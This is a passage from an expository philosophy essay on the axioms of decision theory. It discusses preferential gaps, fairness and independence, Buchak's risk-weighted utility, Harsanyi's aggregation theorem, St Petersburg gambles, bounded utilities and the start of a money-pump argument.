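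A stands for joining, A⁺ for joining with the coat, and B for staying. He prefers A⁺ to A. If he were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require him to prefer A⁺ to B, and he doesn't. So he has no preference between A and B but isn't indifferent between them either. This is called a preferential gap, and completeness forbids it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives several explanations of such cases. Joseph Raz holds that the options can't be compared. Ruth Chang thinks they can, but that they stand in a fourth relation, "parity", besides better, worse and equal. On her account, one option is better than another if every reasonable estimate of the difference in their value favours it. The two are on a par if some estimates favour one and some the other, and incomparable if there are no such estimates. Others think "better"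 is vague, so it is indeterminate which of the usual relations holds.

A defender of completeness can answer that one option is better or the two are equal, and the student doesn't know which. This explains his hesitation but not his reaction to the coat. He could weigh the possible answers by their probabilities and compare the expected values of the two options. If those values differ, he already has a reason to prefer one, and if they are exactly equal, the coat should decide the choice. The defender must therefore say that he is wrong to go on hesitating. That seems fair for a choice between two restaurants, but it is much harder to believe for a choice between his mother and his country, when he may already know everything about both options that could help him. A different defence, which a later section examines, is that preference gaps expose an agent to a money pump.

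Utility theory can do without completeness. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that an agent with gaps can still have a utility function that gives a higher number to whatever she prefers, although a higher number no longer implies a preference. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, represent such an agent by a set of utility functions. X ≽ Y holds exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. Two functions are enough for the student:

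| Option | Function that favours his mother | Function that favours the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He stays | 10 | 4 |
| He joins | 4 | 10 |
| He joins with a warmer coat | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| He stays nearby and helps the Resistance at weekends | 6 | 6 |

The coat is an improvement on both functions, but they rank joining and staying in opposite orders, so he has a gap with or without it. He must still prefer an even coin toss between staying and joining to the weekend compromise, because the toss has an expected utility of 7 on both functions. If he can't toss a coin, theorists disagree about whether he may choose the compromise. Aumann's rule permits it, because no other option ranks above it on both functions. Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule that permits an option only if it ranks top on at least one function or a blend of them, which the compromise doesn't.

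Independence can also produce a preference where the agent sees no grounds for one. Suppose a woman has no preference between a painting and a box of family letters, and adding a small sum of money to either would not give her one. A coin toss she doesn't see decides which item goes in the left crate and which in the right, and someone then puts a dollar in the left crate. Every utility function in the set that represents her preferences gives the left crate the higher expected utility, so she must prefer it. Yet whichever way the coin landed, she has no preference between the crates' contents. The philosopher Caspar Hare has described a rule, "deferentialism", that permits her to take either crate.

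### Fair chances

A hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses this case to present an objection to John Harsanyi from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Harsanyi had used expected utility theory to argue for utilitarianism, which says the best policy is the one with the highest total of individual utilities. In *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, Segal gives each patient a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, so the total is 1 whichever patient gets it. With a coin toss, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so the total is still 1 and the toss is no better by the utilitarian standard.

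The conflict is with independence. Let A be the outcome in which the first patient gets the kidney and B the outcome in which the second does. A hospital manager who thinks these equally good is indifferent between A and B, so independence lets her swap A for B inside the coin toss:

½A + ½B ∼ ½B + ½B = B

She must therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the kidney to the second patient. If she prefers the toss, she violates the axiom.

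She prefers the toss because, although the losing patient gets no kidney either way, after a toss he can't complain that the manager ignored his claim. A defender of independence can object that if the coin lands heads, the manager must then choose between giving the kidney to the first patient and tossing again. If she prefers a toss to a handover, she should keep tossing until the kidney is useless. She can reply that both patients have already had their chance. But then she regards a handover after a fair draw as different from a handover without one, and our fixed list of outcomes doesn't include that difference.

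Broome includes the fairness of the procedure in the outcomes. "The first patient gets the kidney after a fair draw" is then better than "the first patient gets it because the manager chose him", and independence no longer conflicts with valuing a fair draw. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that we need to describe the outcomes more carefully, but doubt that this solves the problem, since nobody has shown exactly how to do it without contradictions. As with Maurice's two versions of home, the theorem would then rely on impossible lotteries, such as one that makes it certain that the first patient wins an even draw.

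Some prefer to count chances as goods in their own right. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, which is worth 1 to whoever receives it. A half chance of getting it may be worth more than 0.5 to each patient. If it is worth 0.6, tossing a coin produces a total of 1.2, so even a utilitarian would choose the toss over giving the kidney directly to either patient.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects independence. Under his alternative, geometric rationality, an agent may have several utility functions, each scaled from 0 to 1, and ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities. With two equally weighted functions, this is the square root of their product. Giving the kidney to either patient scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while tossing a coin scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Such an agent can therefore prefer the toss to either certain result, which no coherent agent does.

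Garrabrant's own example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice would like Atlanta and Bob would like Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a wonderful job in California. Suppose their utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 1, 0.4 and 0.4 for Alice, and 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for Bob:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Geometric mean |
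| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| California if he gets the job, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| California if he gets the job, otherwise Boston | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but if California is possible, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback. Independence forbids this combination. Garrabrant defends it as fair because Bob does so well if he gets the job that he can give way if he doesn't, and Garrabrant thinks one person can treat her own competing desires the same way. The bargain is reasonable for the couple to strike beforehand, but once the job has gone to someone else, Bob gives up Boston in return for a benefit he never received.

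Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, this one also requires a fixed zero for each utility function. Adding 1 to all of Bob's utilities doesn't change his preferences, but it makes Atlanta score higher than Boston. Somebody has to choose Bob's zero, because his preferences between lotteries don't determine it.

### Caring about risk itself

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known problem for independence. Imagine a draw with 100 numbered tickets and four ways of assigning the prizes:

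| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L₁ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L₂ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₃ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₄ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L₁ to L₂. In both lotteries they will probably win nothing, and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer L₄ to L₃, because L₄ makes them millionaires for certain. No utility function fits both preferences. Let $0 have a utility of 0, and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Then:

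- L₁ ≻ L₂ requires 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.
- L₄ ≻ L₃ requires u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, and subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides gives 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅.

These contradict each other. The table also shows the argument for the axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whether you choose L₁ or L₂, and the same whether you choose L₃ or L₄, so it seems that you can ignore them. If you cover the last column, which represents those tickets, L₁ is identical to L₃ and L₂ to L₄, so you face the same decision twice.

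Someone who makes the usual choices can answer that covering the column hides what she cares about. L₄ guarantees her a million dollars, and that guarantee is a property of the whole lottery rather than of any single ticket. Lara Buchak has built a theory around this idea and summarises it in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017). She thinks that rational people can differ in their attitude to risk as well as in their utilities and probabilities. In expected utility theory, caution can come only from the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first.

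Treating all caution in this way has odd consequences for larger sums. Suppose an expected utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large.

To calculate risk-weighted expected utility, list a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst, which the agent is sure to get at least, and then add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting it:

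REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the less likely an improvement is, the less it counts, and the agent avoids risk.

Buchak's example is a man choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). He gets at least 1 for certain, 3 more with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.3 and a last 1 with probability 0.01. Expected utility slightly favours the start-up:

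1 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.01 × 1) = 4.01

With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 3.10, so he takes the stable job. If r(p) is the square root of p, he is drawn to risk, and the start-up is worth 4.88.

The same function, r(p) = p², allows Allais's pattern. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. L₁ is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, more than L₂ at 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. L₃ is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, less than L₄ at 1. Both rankings match the popular preferences. Buchak proved that this formula can describe anyone who satisfies certain weaker axioms. The probability and risk functions are unique, and the utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit.

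A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Risk and Rationality*, the book in which Buchak developed her theory, lists two other responses to Allais. We can say that the usual choices are irrational, or we can describe the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing in L₃ means having turned down a guaranteed million, so we might write that outcome as "$0 and regret". But the regret would have to be severe. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2, the usual choices are consistent only if "$0 and regret" has a utility below −1. Regret would have to make going home with nothing worse by more than winning a million would make it better. That may be true of some people. Buchak argues, however, that her theory isn't just expected utility theory with more complicated outcomes, and a person who never feels regret might still want the guarantee.

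I don't think either side can show here that the other is irrational.

Allais's table is compatible both with judging a lottery one ticket at a time, as a defender of the axiom does, and with judging it as a whole, as Buchak does.

Her theory doesn't support the hospital manager's preference for a coin toss, although she and the manager both reject independence. For patients with r(p) = p², a half chance of the kidney is worth only 0.25 each, so the toss produces a total of 0.5, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient outright. If the manager instead applies the formula to the two outcomes, which she thinks equally good, the toss is worth the same as either outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson find that theories of this kind support the toss only under special assumptions about how the manager's attitudes relate to the patients'.

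### A spectrum of pains

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have used a long series of pains to argue that even transitivity fails. Suppose we can measure a pain's intensity from 1, a faint ache, to 100, the worst agony. The series starts with one year at intensity 100, followed by two years at 99, four years at 98 and so on. Each pain is barely milder than the one before but lasts twice as long, so it seems worse. After 99 steps we reach a faint ache that lasts about 6 × 10²⁹ years. By transitivity, the ache is worse than the year of agony. Many people think the opposite, so their judgements form a cycle.

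We can't assign numbers to these pains that fit all the judgements. If the badness increased at every step, the ache at the end would have to be worse than the first pain. Someone who keeps transitivity must either accept that it is or deny that every step makes things worse.

Temkin explains the cycle by arguing that different factors matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, we compare how long they last. When one is agony and the other a faint ache, intensity matters so much that no difference in duration can outweigh it. Rachels holds a similar view about pleasure. Huemer reports Rachels's claim that a moment of ecstasy is better than any duration of mild contentment.

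A defender of transitivity can reply that nobody has a reliable sense of 10²⁹ years, which is far longer than the age of the universe, so we should distrust our judgement about the ache before we distrust the axiom. This is a good reply, but it also applies to many of the steps, since most of the series lasts longer than anyone can imagine. The defender can also appeal to the bounded utilities from the headache case, under which doubling the length of a pain eventually stops making up for a slight drop in intensity, but it is hard to say where this happens. It would be strange if doubling the length made up for the drop at intensity 51 but not at 50. Allowing preferential gaps makes this less strange, because there could be a stretch of the series in which neither of two neighbouring pains is worse than the other, but that means giving up completeness.

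A similar problem arises for gambles. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Suppose you start with a guaranteed prize and repeatedly exchange it for a vastly larger one that you are slightly less likely to win. If every exchange is an improvement and transitivity holds, you should give up the guaranteed prize for a minute chance of an enormous one. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless. If some exchange isn't an improvement, you would pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They call this timid. The third option is to deny transitivity.

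In the 1980s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a formal theory that doesn't require preferences to be transitive. It replaces the utility of a single option with a number for each pair of options, φ(X, Y), which is positive when the agent prefers X to Y and changes sign when the options are swapped. Suppose that φ is 1 for agony over a medium pain, 1 for the medium pain over an ache and 1 for the ache over agony. The agent's preferences go in a circle, so whichever pain she picks, she prefers another. But φ for a lottery is the average over its outcomes, so a lottery with an equal chance of each pain scores (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 against each of them. She can choose that lottery without preferring any of the three pains to it.

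### Which conflicts a finer description removes

If people can add to the list of outcomes, fairness is the easiest of these values to make coherent. The losing patient has suffered something different if the manager ignored his claim, and Broome's longer description includes this difference, which people already cared about.

Independence rules out some kinds of concern with risk but not others. A person who turns down L₃ because she dreads regret can count the regret as part of the outcome and satisfy the axiom. But the axiom excludes someone who expects no regret and gives more weight to what happens if things go badly. We could add "without a guarantee" to each of her outcomes, but that would treat her attitude to the lottery as an attitude to the prizes, and she says it isn't one.

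Whether continuity rules out absolute priority also depends on what the person objects to. If she thinks it wrong to gamble with a life, she can treat a safe return from the pharmacy as worse than a quiet evening at home, because the drive exposed someone to a risk. Her refusal to drive is then consistent with continuity. If she cares only about whether people die, a safe return is as good as a quiet evening, and continuity rules out her refusal.

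The spectrum of pains is harder to redescribe. We could list a year of agony as a separate outcome for each alternative, as Herb did with his shares, but the agony feels the same whether the alternative was a slightly milder pain or a faint ache. Transitivity therefore does restrict anyone who judges pains by how they feel.

Redescription helps least with the student, because splitting his outcomes gives him more things to compare and leaves him just as torn. The gap in his preferences may disappear if a preference is only a disposition to choose, since he will eventually do one thing or the other. But if a preference is a judgement, he hasn't made one, and he violates completeness however finely we describe the choice between his mother and the war.

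## What follows when the axioms are joined to further premises

Coherence requires the student to rank his mother and the war, but he can rank them in either order. The axioms have much stronger consequences when combined with a further premise that looks hard to deny. In 1955 Harsanyi used them to argue that anyone who chooses on behalf of a group should add up its members' utilities. Other theorists have used them to argue that there is a limit to how good or bad anything can be. How much of each conclusion depends on the added premise rather than on the axioms?

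### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose an official ranks lotteries on behalf of a society. She and all its members are coherent, and she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. This last condition is known as Pareto indifference. Harsanyi proved that her utility function is then a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant, which Mongin (1994) writes as:

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

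Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this for two people, Ann and Bob, who are about to receive some fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. On the official's scale, let two coconuts have a social utility of 0 and two bananas a social utility of 1. We want to find the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

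We start with the cases in which one of them gets a coconut. Let w be the social utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and let v be the social utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so the official must also be indifferent. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore has a social utility of 0.6w. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has a social utility of 0.5v.

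Now compare two ways of using a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both rows, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. Neither of them prefers one row to the other, so the official doesn't either, and the rows have the same expected social utility:

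0.5 × U(apple, strawberry) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 × 0.6w + 0.5 × 0.5v

U(apple, strawberry) = 0.6w + 0.5v

This is Ann's utility times one weight plus Bob's utility times another. Running the argument again with two bananas gives w + v = 1, but nothing in the premises fixes w itself, and the official's choices depend on it:

| Allocation | Equal weights | Ann's weight 0.75, Bob's 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
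| Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| Banana for Ann, coconut for Bob | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Coconut for Ann, banana for Bob | 0.5 | 0.25 |

### Where the sum comes from

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem adds a Pareto condition to coherence. Suppose an official chooses policies for Ann and Bob, all three have coherent preferences, and she is indifferent between two policies whenever Ann and Bob both are. Her utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs. The sum depends on coherence, which requires her to value a lottery at its expected utility, so a fifty-fifty lottery is worth half the sum of its outcomes' utilities. But coherence alone gives her no reason to care about Ann and Bob. A ruler who wants only a bigger palace can be perfectly coherent. He violates the Pareto condition because he would prefer a policy that enlarged his palace to one that didn't, even if his subjects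 liked both equally.

But Pareto indifference doesn't require goodwill. A cruel ruler who gives each subject a weight of −1 is also indifferent whenever all of them are. To exclude him, we need a stronger condition, under which a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Every weight is then positive. The theorem therefore shows what form benevolence takes in a coherent person who already has it, not that coherent people must be benevolent.

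That is still a significant restriction. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that someone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. In the fruit example, using the coin separately always leaves one person with a coconut and the other with something nicer, while using it together leaves them about equally well off. Diamond's objection about the kidney and the coin toss is to independence rather than to the Pareto condition.

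### Is this utilitarianism?

Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem does not show that these utilities measure welfare.

Suppose we could measure welfare independently of utility, and each person's utility turned out to be the square root of their welfare. Total welfare is the same whether two people are both at 5 or one is at 10 and the other at 0. But the utilities add up to √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 in the equal outcome and √10 + 0 ≈ 3.16 in the unequal one, so an official who maximises the sum of utilities prefers the equal outcome. She agrees with prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, rather than with utilitarians.

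Harsanyi never accepted the point. In an imaginary conversation that Sen wrote, Sen's spokesman says that his welfare numbers come from introspection and need no basis in anyone's behaviour. Harsanyi later complained that Sen wanted to add up utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and he called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

Sen was right about the logic, but the square root also affects a person's attitude to risk, whatever we call utility. Someone with this utility function is indifferent between a welfare of 2.5 for certain and an even chance of 10 or 0, because √2.5 ≈ 1.58 is half of √10. The same curve makes her cautious about her own welfare and makes the official favour the worse off. In *General and Personal Good*, Broome takes this link between prioritarianism and risk aversion, and between utilitarianism and risk neutrality, to be central to the theorem. Someone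 who thinks that people have no reason to avoid fair gambles with their own welfare, but that society should still give priority to the worse off, can't accept all of Harsanyi's premises. Each view is coherent on its own, and they conflict only when we add the Pareto condition.

To get utilitarianism from the axioms, we need to add what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives her at least as much expected welfare. Broome admits this seems implausible at first, since it implies that staking your whole welfare on double or nothing is as good for you as keeping it. His reply to Sen is that welfare may have no quantities of its own until we choose a way to measure it, and the hypothesis provides one. If a coin toss between a banana and a coconut is as good for Ann as a pear, we can say the pear lies halfway between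 the two in welfare.

Greaves defends a milder version of this reply with an analogy about boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by checking which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. She thinks "twice as much welfare" was similarly indeterminate when the early utilitarians used it, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise.

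There are other ways to make the measurement of welfare precise. Health economists ask how many years in one state of health are worth a year in another, which assumes that a life's welfare is the sum of its years' welfare. A hedonist might count the smallest noticeable steps of pleasure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list six such methods, most of which make some assumption as questionable as Bernoulli's hypothesis. These alternatives support Greaves's claim that ordinary talk of welfare doesn't settle the matter, but they also allow a prioritarian to choose a different measure and go on disagreeing. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome recommends not using "utility" for welfare, because the double meaning has caused so many mistakes.

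A different defence, from Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), starts with someone who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. If she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, his theorem applies to her, and she evaluates outcomes by a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum. This makes the theorem relevant to utilitarians, but it won't persuade anyone else to become one, because the argument assumes the adding up of welfare that the theorem was supposed to justify.

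### Whose utility counts for more?

Even if utility measures welfare, the official could give Ann three times Bob's weight. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten doesn't change his preferences, so we can't determine the fair scale from the preferences. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi has established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of welfare. Swapping Ann's and Bob's levels then makes no difference, so the official must use the same utility function for both. But to apply the principle, we have to know when Ann is as well off as Bob. Broome has suggested that ethical judgements help determine this, so that saying one person's benefit is larger is partly saying that it counts for more. The philosopher Jacob Nebel prefers the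 view that we can compare people's welfare independently of such judgements. Equal weights are close to true by definition if Broome is right, whereas on Nebel's view they express a moral commitment that people could coherently reject.

Impartiality has another odd consequence. If welfare relates to utility in the same way for everybody, the same degree of caution about welfare must be right for everybody. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that if we must all share one attitude to risk, neutrality is the natural choice because it is symmetrical. But someone who finds it incredible that we must all share one attitude could equally take this consequence as evidence against the premises.

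### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which two gentlemen considering a duel disagree about who will win. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which would be fatal. A duel is worth p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5 to a man who thinks he will win with probability p, so he wants to fight if p is above 5/6. Each man is 85% sure that he will win, so both want to fight, and an official who respects unanimous preferences must approve. But the two utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so if she weights the men equally, she will think the duel worse than not fighting, whatever she believes about the result. She could think it worthwhile only if she gave one man more than five times the other's weight.

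Mongin proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) that the conflict is general. If people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, an official who maximises expected utility and respects unanimity has to adopt one person's ranking. If she must also satisfy the stronger Pareto condition, no ranking meets all the requirements, because adopting one person's ranking would mean ignoring everyone else's preferences whenever that person was indifferent.

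Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, weakened the axioms to allow a wide range of other theories of choice, and found that preferences can still be aggregated consistently only if everyone maximises expected utility and shares the same beliefs.

Gilboa and his co-authors blame the Pareto condition. The gentlemen agree about the duel only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite wishes, so their agreement is no reason for anyone else to approve. If we require the official to respect unanimity only about lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on, her utility must again be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and her probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs.

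People can agree on a probability for bad reasons too. Suppose Ann sees one coin land heads, and Bob sees another land heads. Each thinks there is an even chance that the two coins differ, so both might accept a bet that they do at generous odds, although together they know enough to be sure of losing. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, therefore separate what the official should want from what she should believe. Their Pareto condition applies to sequences of events about which even people with very different beliefs come closer and closer to agreement, such as the value of a digit far along in the decimal expansion of an unknown number. The official must still add up utilities, but the condition does not determine her beliefs.

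### A gamble better than all its prizes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and it allows utilities to grow without limit. An agent for whom n happy lives have a utility of n is coherent, because every such lottery has a finite expected utility. Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes can have infinite expected utility, so her coherence is no longer guaranteed if we also ask her to rank those.

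In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine a woman called Lin, who values every dollar equally. A version of the gamble that pays nothing after n tosses is worth this much to her:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + … + (1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ) = n dollars

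The full gamble never pays less than this version and sometimes pays more. So Lin must value it at more than n dollars, whatever n is. But it is certain to pay a finite sum, so she prefers the gamble to every prize she could win from it.

Bernoulli's logarithm solves the problem for these prizes. If utility is the logarithm of money, the gamble is worth only $4 to someone who owns nothing else. But the problem comes back if we choose bigger prizes, so that their utilities double instead of their dollar values. We can do this for any utility function without an upper limit. A utility function is called bounded if it has both an upper and a lower limit.

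Lin violates continuity when we include this gamble. She prefers the gamble to $1 and $1 to nothing, so continuity requires that some small chance p of the gamble, with nothing otherwise, be worse than $1. But p × n exceeds 1 once n is large enough, so she would give up the dollar for even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the gamble. Hausner's way of doing without continuity doesn't solve the problem. No utility fits the gamble, whatever kind of numbers we use, because any outcome better than every finite sum of money is better than the gamble, which can pay only a finite sum, and any other outcome is worse.

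An agent who values a St Petersburg gamble above any finite sum makes choices that she could have known she would regret. Suppose Lin owns a ticket for one such gamble, and a stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket for another. Lin has to travel to make the swap, but the trip costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Since her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won.

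Russell and Isaacs trace these troubles to a stronger form of independence, which they call Countable Independence. Ordinary independence implies that if a lottery has finitely many parts, improving some of them improves the whole. Countable Independence extends this to infinitely many parts. Suppose we replace each prize in the St Petersburg gamble with a fresh St Petersburg ticket. Lin thinks every replacement is an improvement, so by Countable Independence the new lottery should be better than the old one. But the new lottery gives her a St Petersburg ticket for certain, with the same chances of the same prizes as before, so the gamble would have to be better than itself.

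Agents who satisfy Countable Independence, along with completeness and transitivity, are exactly those whose utilities are lists of bounded numbers compared in dictionary order. Such an agent can still put lives before headaches, but she can't value an endless series of goods so that each is at least twice as good as the one before.

### Savage's last axiom

Savage's theory covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, and his axioms rule out unbounded utilities. Under his last axiom, you may not prefer act B to act A if you would rather have A than any outcome B could produce. Consider a sweetened version of the St Petersburg gamble that pays $3 instead of $2 when the first toss lands heads. By the sure-thing principle, Lin must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one. But she also prefers the plain gamble to every sum the sweetened one could pay, so by the last axiom she may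 not prefer the sweetened gamble. Anyone with unbounded utilities faces a contradiction of this kind.

The four axioms, as used in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, do not require utilities to be bounded. The bound follows when an agent must also rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes and obey a rule for comparing them. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utilities and the better-behaved infinite gambles. Some infinite gambles cause no difficulty for Lin. For example, a gamble that pays n dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive integer n, has an expected value of $2.

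Leaving out the difficult gambles keeps Lin coherent, but it is hard to justify. Russell and Isaacs point out that we often face questions with no finite list of possible answers, such as exactly what we will see when we look out of the window. They also argue that the usual reasons for accepting independence, such as not paying to avoid information, support the infinite version just as well. This is a strong argument against people who accept independence for those reasons, but someone who already rejects independence, as Buchak does, can reject both versions.

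### Twice as many lives

An agent who thinks that twice as many good lives are always twice as good, and who takes utility to measure goodness, has unbounded utilities. If she also satisfies the four axioms for finite lotteries, she is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. In their example, you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. If utility is proportional to years, each trade multiplies your expected utility by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so you should accept them all. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra years.

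Bounded utilities put a stop to this. Suppose n billion good lives have a utility of n/(n + 10), which rises towards 1 and never reaches it. The woman would then prefer 10 trillion lives for certain to a 99.9% chance of any number, however large. Beckstead and Thomas find such timidity implausible for lives, and object that her choices would also depend on people she can't affect. With the same formula, compare 10 billion new lives for certain with a 60% chance of 40 billion:

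| Other people who exist | 10 billion for certain | 60% chance of 40 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 90 billion | 0.909 | 0.917 |

Suppose an agent with bounded utilities takes the certain lives if nobody else exists, but the gamble if 90 billion people once lived in a distant galaxy. It seems absurd that her choice should depend on people it can't affect. But Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, argues that the general principle behind this objection, that we can ignore whatever our choices don't affect, is inconsistent with recklessness. A restricted version of the principle still supports the objection, so the objection has some force against bounded utilities, but it doesn't settle the dispute in favor of recklessness.

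Limits on the value of a long life seem just as strange. The philosopher Vann McGee objected that if utility is bounded, there must be some date so distant that you should prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of bliss starting then. Russell and Isaacs agree that this preference looks weird, and they are even more troubled by similar cases about saving large numbers of people. They conclude that they aren't sure what to think.

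The woman can keep her opinion about lives if she gives up the assumption that utility measures goodness. She can say that two trillion lives are exactly twice as good as one trillion, and still refuse to risk the first trillion for an almost even chance of the second, or for a very good chance. Her utilities are then bounded although goodness isn't, just as Sen thought that utility could be the square root of welfare. She can't take this position if she follows Broome and lets preferences between lotteries define how much better one outcome is than another. She would then have to accept that additional lives eventually add less and less value, or give up Countable Independence.

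## Whether incoherent agents lose by their own standards

Harsanyi's theorem and the limits on utility matter only to someone who accepts the axioms. The best-known reason to accept them is that people whose preferences violate them can end up paying for things they could have kept for free. This argument assumes no view about what is worth wanting, so if it works, it shows that incoherent people lose by their own standards.

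### One cent at a time

The traveller whose preferences go in a circle prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Suppose each preference is worth at least a few cents to her, and she holds a ticket to Cardiff. A dealer makes her three offers:

1. For one cent, she can swap Cardiff for Amsterdam.
2. For one cent, she can swap Amsterdam for Bangkok.
3. For one cent, she can swap Bangkok for Cardiff.

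Each offer gives her something she prefers, so she accepts all three. She ends up with her original ticket and three cents less, and the dealer can repeat the offers.

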